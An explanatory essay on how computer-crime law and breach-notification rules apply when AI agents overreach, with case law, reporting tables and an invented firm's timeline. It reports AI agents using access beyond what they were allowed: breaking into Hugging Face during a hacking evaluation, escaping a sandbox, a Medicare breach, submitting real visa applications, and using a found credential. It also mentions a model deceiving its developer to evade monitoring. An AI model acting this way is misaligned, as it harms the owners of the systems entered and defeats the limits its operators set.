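OpenAI waited weeks to tell Services Australia about its agent's break-in. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could decide for themselves whether to notify, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Elsewhere, an operator may have only a day or two to report, and may also have to consider whether the access was a crime. Whether it must report and whether the access was criminal both depend on facts that investigators of an agent incident often don't have yet.

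### Permission and purpose in US law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US hacking statute, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. A person with authorised access exceeds it when they use it to obtain or alter information they are "not entitled so to obtain or alter", as the law firm Gibson Dunn (2021) explains.

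In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a police sergeant did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when he used a database for an improper purpose. Nathan Van Buren, who worked in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His login was valid and he was allowed to look up plates, but only for police work.

Much of the argument was about the word "so". The government read it as covering the circumstances, in which case Van Buren was not entitled to obtain the information for a private reason. The majority read it as referring only to the access he had been given, through which he could properly obtain the information. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes Justice Barrett's phrase for the test, "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", meaning that a person either can or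 cannot enter a system or a particular area within it.

Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* describes two of the majority's other concerns about the government's reading. That reading would make criminals of millions of people who break an employer's computer policy, and liability would depend on whether the employer had worded its rule as a limit on access or on use.

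Overreach by an agent looks a lot like Van Buren's search, since both use a valid credential for a purpose that whoever granted it did not intend. A case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 involved even less of an access barrier, because anyone may submit the form in question. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and, over several months, submitted 20 incomplete visa applications that the department certainly didn't want.

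ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that Barrett's opinion for the Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates. Suppose a customer gives the invented firm's update agent an account that can open all the customer's repositories, but the contract limits the firm to ten of them. Opening an eleventh would exceed the agent's authorisation if contracts count as gates, but not if only technical barriers do.

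This question arises much less with the firm's own 200 repositories, because a firm can hardly trespass on its own system. But if an agent exceeds its scope there and customers get wrong bills as a result, they can still bring claims.

### Credentials that belong to somebody else

An operator is in a weaker position if its agent used a credential it had found. Van Buren used his own login, but an agent using someone else's token gets access only because the system misidentifies it as the token's owner.

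In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose associates had used a current employee's login after the company had withdrawn their own access. The court found that they had acted without authorisation even though the employee had agreed. An agent that uses a token it finds in a file doesn't even have the account holder's consent. *Nosal* is older than *Van Buren*, but it was decided on the words "without authorization", and the Supreme Court in *Van Buren* was interpreting "exceeds authorized access".

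The answer is less clear if the owner has published the credential, as with the New South Wales crime map. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same appeals court reasoned that "without authorization" probably does not apply to web pages open to everyone, which would help an operator in the crime map case. A private key left in a public file by mistake is different, because the public can read the file but has not been invited to use the account.

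State law can also cover more conduct than federal law. The appeals court held in *United States v. Christensen* (2015) that California's computer crime statute can cover a person who logs in with a valid password and then takes or uses the data improperly. Overreach that is lawful under *Van Buren* might still break California law.

### Knowledge and intent in UK law

Section 1 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires three things:

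- The person causes a computer to perform a function, intending to secure access to a program or data.
- That access is unauthorised.
- The person knows this at the time.

A person's access is unauthorised if they neither control access of that kind nor have consent from somebody who does. A limit on someone's job can be enough to withhold consent. In *Allison*, a 1999 extradition case, an American Express employee opened customers' accounts that were not assigned to her and passed on details that others used for fraud. The House of Lords held that this access was unauthorised, although no technical barrier had stopped her.

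On that reasoning, an agent that opens the eleventh repository in the example above would lack authority. UK law is stricter than *Van Buren* on whether access was authorised, but carelessness is not enough under section 1, because somebody must have known that the access was unauthorised. Under section 3, which covers impairing a computer or its data, recklessness about the damage is enough, but somebody must still have known that the act was unauthorised.

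### When no person intended the access

An agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor has to find a human or a company with the required state of mind. Suppose H. Berg tells the update agent to keep components up to date, and the agent uses a supplier's key from a public file. Berg intended it to use some outside systems, but not the one this key opens. If the agent's reasoning includes a statement that the key belongs to the supplier, that is good evidence of what the model wrote, but almost no evidence of what Berg knew. It is unsettled whether a court could treat such text as the company's own knowledge.

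The case against a company gets stronger if it keeps running the same agents in the same way after seeing earlier incidents. But those incidents show the company only that an agent may break into something, and a statute like the Computer Misuse Act seems to require something closer to knowing that the agent is about to enter a particular server without permission. In *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. He called that a likely criminal violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The hypothetical differs from the real incident only in that intent would be easier to find.

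On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) filed a civil suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, under California's computer crime law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, in effect since January. Under that section, a defendant that developed or used an AI cannot argue in its defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

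This is of limited help to LASST, because the section removes a defence but LASST must still show that OpenAI acted "knowingly". The section also applies to harm to the plaintiff, and according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), LASST says it knows of no autonomous agent that has hacked it. LASST instead claims a right to sue under the state's unfair competition law. Its founder decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it would not. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

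### Four duties to notify

The duties to report an incident depend much less on anyone's intent. Four of them could apply to an agent incident:

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | First deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | Organisations that decide how personal data is used, if they are in the EU or serve or monitor people there | A personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | Data protection authority |
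| NIS2 Directive, Article 23 | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and cloud computing | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours after becoming aware | National cybersecurity authority or response team |
| US securities rule, Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Companies that file US securities reports, with a separate form for many foreign ones | A cybersecurity incident that the company judges material to investors | Four business days after that judgement | The public |
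| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most heavily trained AI models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | The state's Office of Emergency Services |

Each EU member state implements NIS2 through its own law, so details vary. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR's breach notification deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only when a breach is likely to cause a high risk, so companies should check which version is in force.

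The required contents are fairly short:

- **GDPR:** the nature of the breach, a contact, the likely consequences and the measures taken. Where possible, the report also gives the kinds and approximate numbers of people and records.
- **NIS2:** first, whether the organisation suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether other countries may be affected. An assessment of severity and impact follows within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report, including the likely root cause, within a month of that.
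- **US securities rule:** the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its impact on the company.
- **SB 53:** the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model, as the legal database CounselStack sets out.

An operator cannot avoid the first three by calling its agent's action a mistake. The GDPR covers accidental disclosure as well as unlawful disclosure. NIS2 defines an incident by its effect on data or services. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted its rule in 2023, it wrote that an accident can count as a cybersecurity incident even if nobody acted maliciously.

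These three duties mostly fall on the organisation whose own data or systems were affected. If an agent enters another organisation's server, that organisation has to report it, but may not know that anything happened. The agent's operator has the transcript but often has no duty to share it.

### The invented firm on two clocks

Suppose the invented firm runs its billing program as an online service with customers in three EU countries, and is large enough for NIS2 to apply. At 9 am on Monday 21 September, an investigator confirms that the agent copied a file of 4,000 people's names and bills into a repository that outside contractors can read. The shared account could have reached similar files on 60,000 people. The wrong bills have also cost customers enough to make the incident significant under NIS2.

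| Due | Under NIS2 | Under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday morning | An early warning that an incident has happened, that customers in three countries are affected, and that the cause is unknown | Nothing yet |
| Thursday morning | A first assessment: the bills have been wrong since 14 September, and the firm has restored the old rounding | A notice that the breach affects at least 4,000 people and possibly up to 60,000, and that the contractors' access has ended |
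| Later | A final report by 24 October, or a progress report if the firm is still dealing with the incident | Further details as the firm finds them |

By Thursday the firm still can't say whether the agent misread its task or followed planted instructions, and neither rule requires it to. Article 33 allows the firm to supply information in phases, so it can report the lower and upper bounds now and narrow them later. The NIS2 question about malicious acts doesn't suit overreach well. On Tuesday the firm can truthfully answer that it has no evidence of a malicious act but has not ruled out a prompt injection.

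It can be hard to say when the notification period began. EU data protection authorities treat an organisation as aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that personal data has been compromised, and they allow a short investigation first. An unexplained push in the log the week before would probably not have given the firm that certainty. The firm may never reach it for the other 56,000 people, because its code host doesn't log reads.

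If the firm were listed in New York, the US securities rule would give it four business days to report the incident, starting when it decided that the incident was material. It would have to make that decision without unreasonable delay. If it decided on Friday 2 October, the filing would be due on Thursday 8 October. The firm could state in the filing that some details were still missing and amend it later. Doubt about an incident's reach can delay the decision on materiality, and therefore the report to investors, but it does not extend the two European deadlines.

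### Why SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face break-in

SB 53 is the only one of the four written for AI developers. In January 2026, OpenAI was the only company publicly known to be subject to all of SB 53's duties, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Yet a state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

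Three of the statute's four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

KQED says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion looks narrower, because it seems to cover evaluations designed to elicit deception, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. But the state could reach the same result without the exclusion, because it is hard to show that a break-in for a test score materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

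The public cannot get developers' incident reports through records requests, though the state will publish its own report on incidents starting in 2027 (CalMatters, 2025). A developer that fails to comply can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but the state first has to learn that there was an incident to report. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

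### The official inquiries

OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the Australian hearing on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a legal duty to report.

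On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its own review. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described mandatory reporting as settled and promised a regulator with power to impose significant penalties, under a bill planned for 2027. But the review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government did not release the review's findings, so outsiders can't check whether the recommendations fit what went wrong.

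The government will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Under existing laws of this type, such as the UK's on bribery, a company is liable for what someone acting for it did unless it had adequate procedures to prevent it. Applied to agents, such an offence would largely remove the need to find a person who intended the break-in. The dispute would instead be about whether the operator's precautions were good enough. OpenAI is not expected to face penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*, and Albanese called the hack minor.

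The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, as NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* reports. The FTC confirmed the inquiry on 30 September. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The FTC asked for marketing materials and privacy policies as well as documents about the incidents.

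The FTC's demand for marketing materials fits its powers, which cover unfair or deceptive practices. The agency may find it easier to show that a company overstated its product's safety to customers than to show that an agent lacked permission. But a subpoena only demands evidence, and Keith (2026) notes in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

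The White House's stated requirements went further. After the visa applications came to light, its Super Intelligence Force said AI companies must disclose incidents immediately and fix any harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, reports that the force called this a national security obligation but gave no penalty or means of enforcement. A few days later, the force put an official in charge of designing the reporting process. Without a statute or a stated penalty, it's not clear what would happen to a company that didn't disclose an incident.

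### Reporting on suspicion

The best reason to report an incident early is that the affected organisation may have no other way to find out about it, and until it knows, it cannot start repairs or save its logs. Hoefer argues more broadly that governments will deal better with AI harms if everyone works from a shared factual record.

The objection to reporting every suspicion is that most are wrong. In the earlier invented example, a monitor flagged 10,940 sessions, of which only 950 were real cases. A regulator that received all 10,940 would spend most of its time on false alarms and might miss a serious case. California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

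How strong a suspicion needs to be depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected case is real, *D* the harm from delay if it is, and *C* the cost of a false report. Reporting at once is worthwhile if

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Reporting all 10,940 flagged sessions immediately would be justified only if the harm from delaying a real report were at least about 10.5 times the harm from making a false one. The second layer of automated review left about 1,355 sessions, of which 855 were real cases, and this lowered the threshold to about 0.6 times. A short delay for a quick second check is therefore worthwhile, but waiting a month for an investigation usually is not.

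The trade-off between false and late warnings also depends on the recipient. A false warning may waste a few hours of a server owner's time, while a late warning about a real incident can leave stolen credentials in use for weeks. So an operator should probably warn the affected organisation even on a fairly weak suspicion. A regulator can seldom replace a password or save a log, so it does less harm to make the regulator wait for a confirmed case or a monthly list of unconfirmed ones.

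Companies will report sooner if doing so doesn't increase their legal risk. Under NIS2, notifying already does not in itself increase liability, and HeadTopics reports that Australia expects to give some protection to companies that report on time. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* describes a similar move in the US by the Super Intelligence Force in November. Companies might then protect themselves by reporting everything and investigating very little, but they would have much less incentive to do so if the protection depended on a proper follow-up report.
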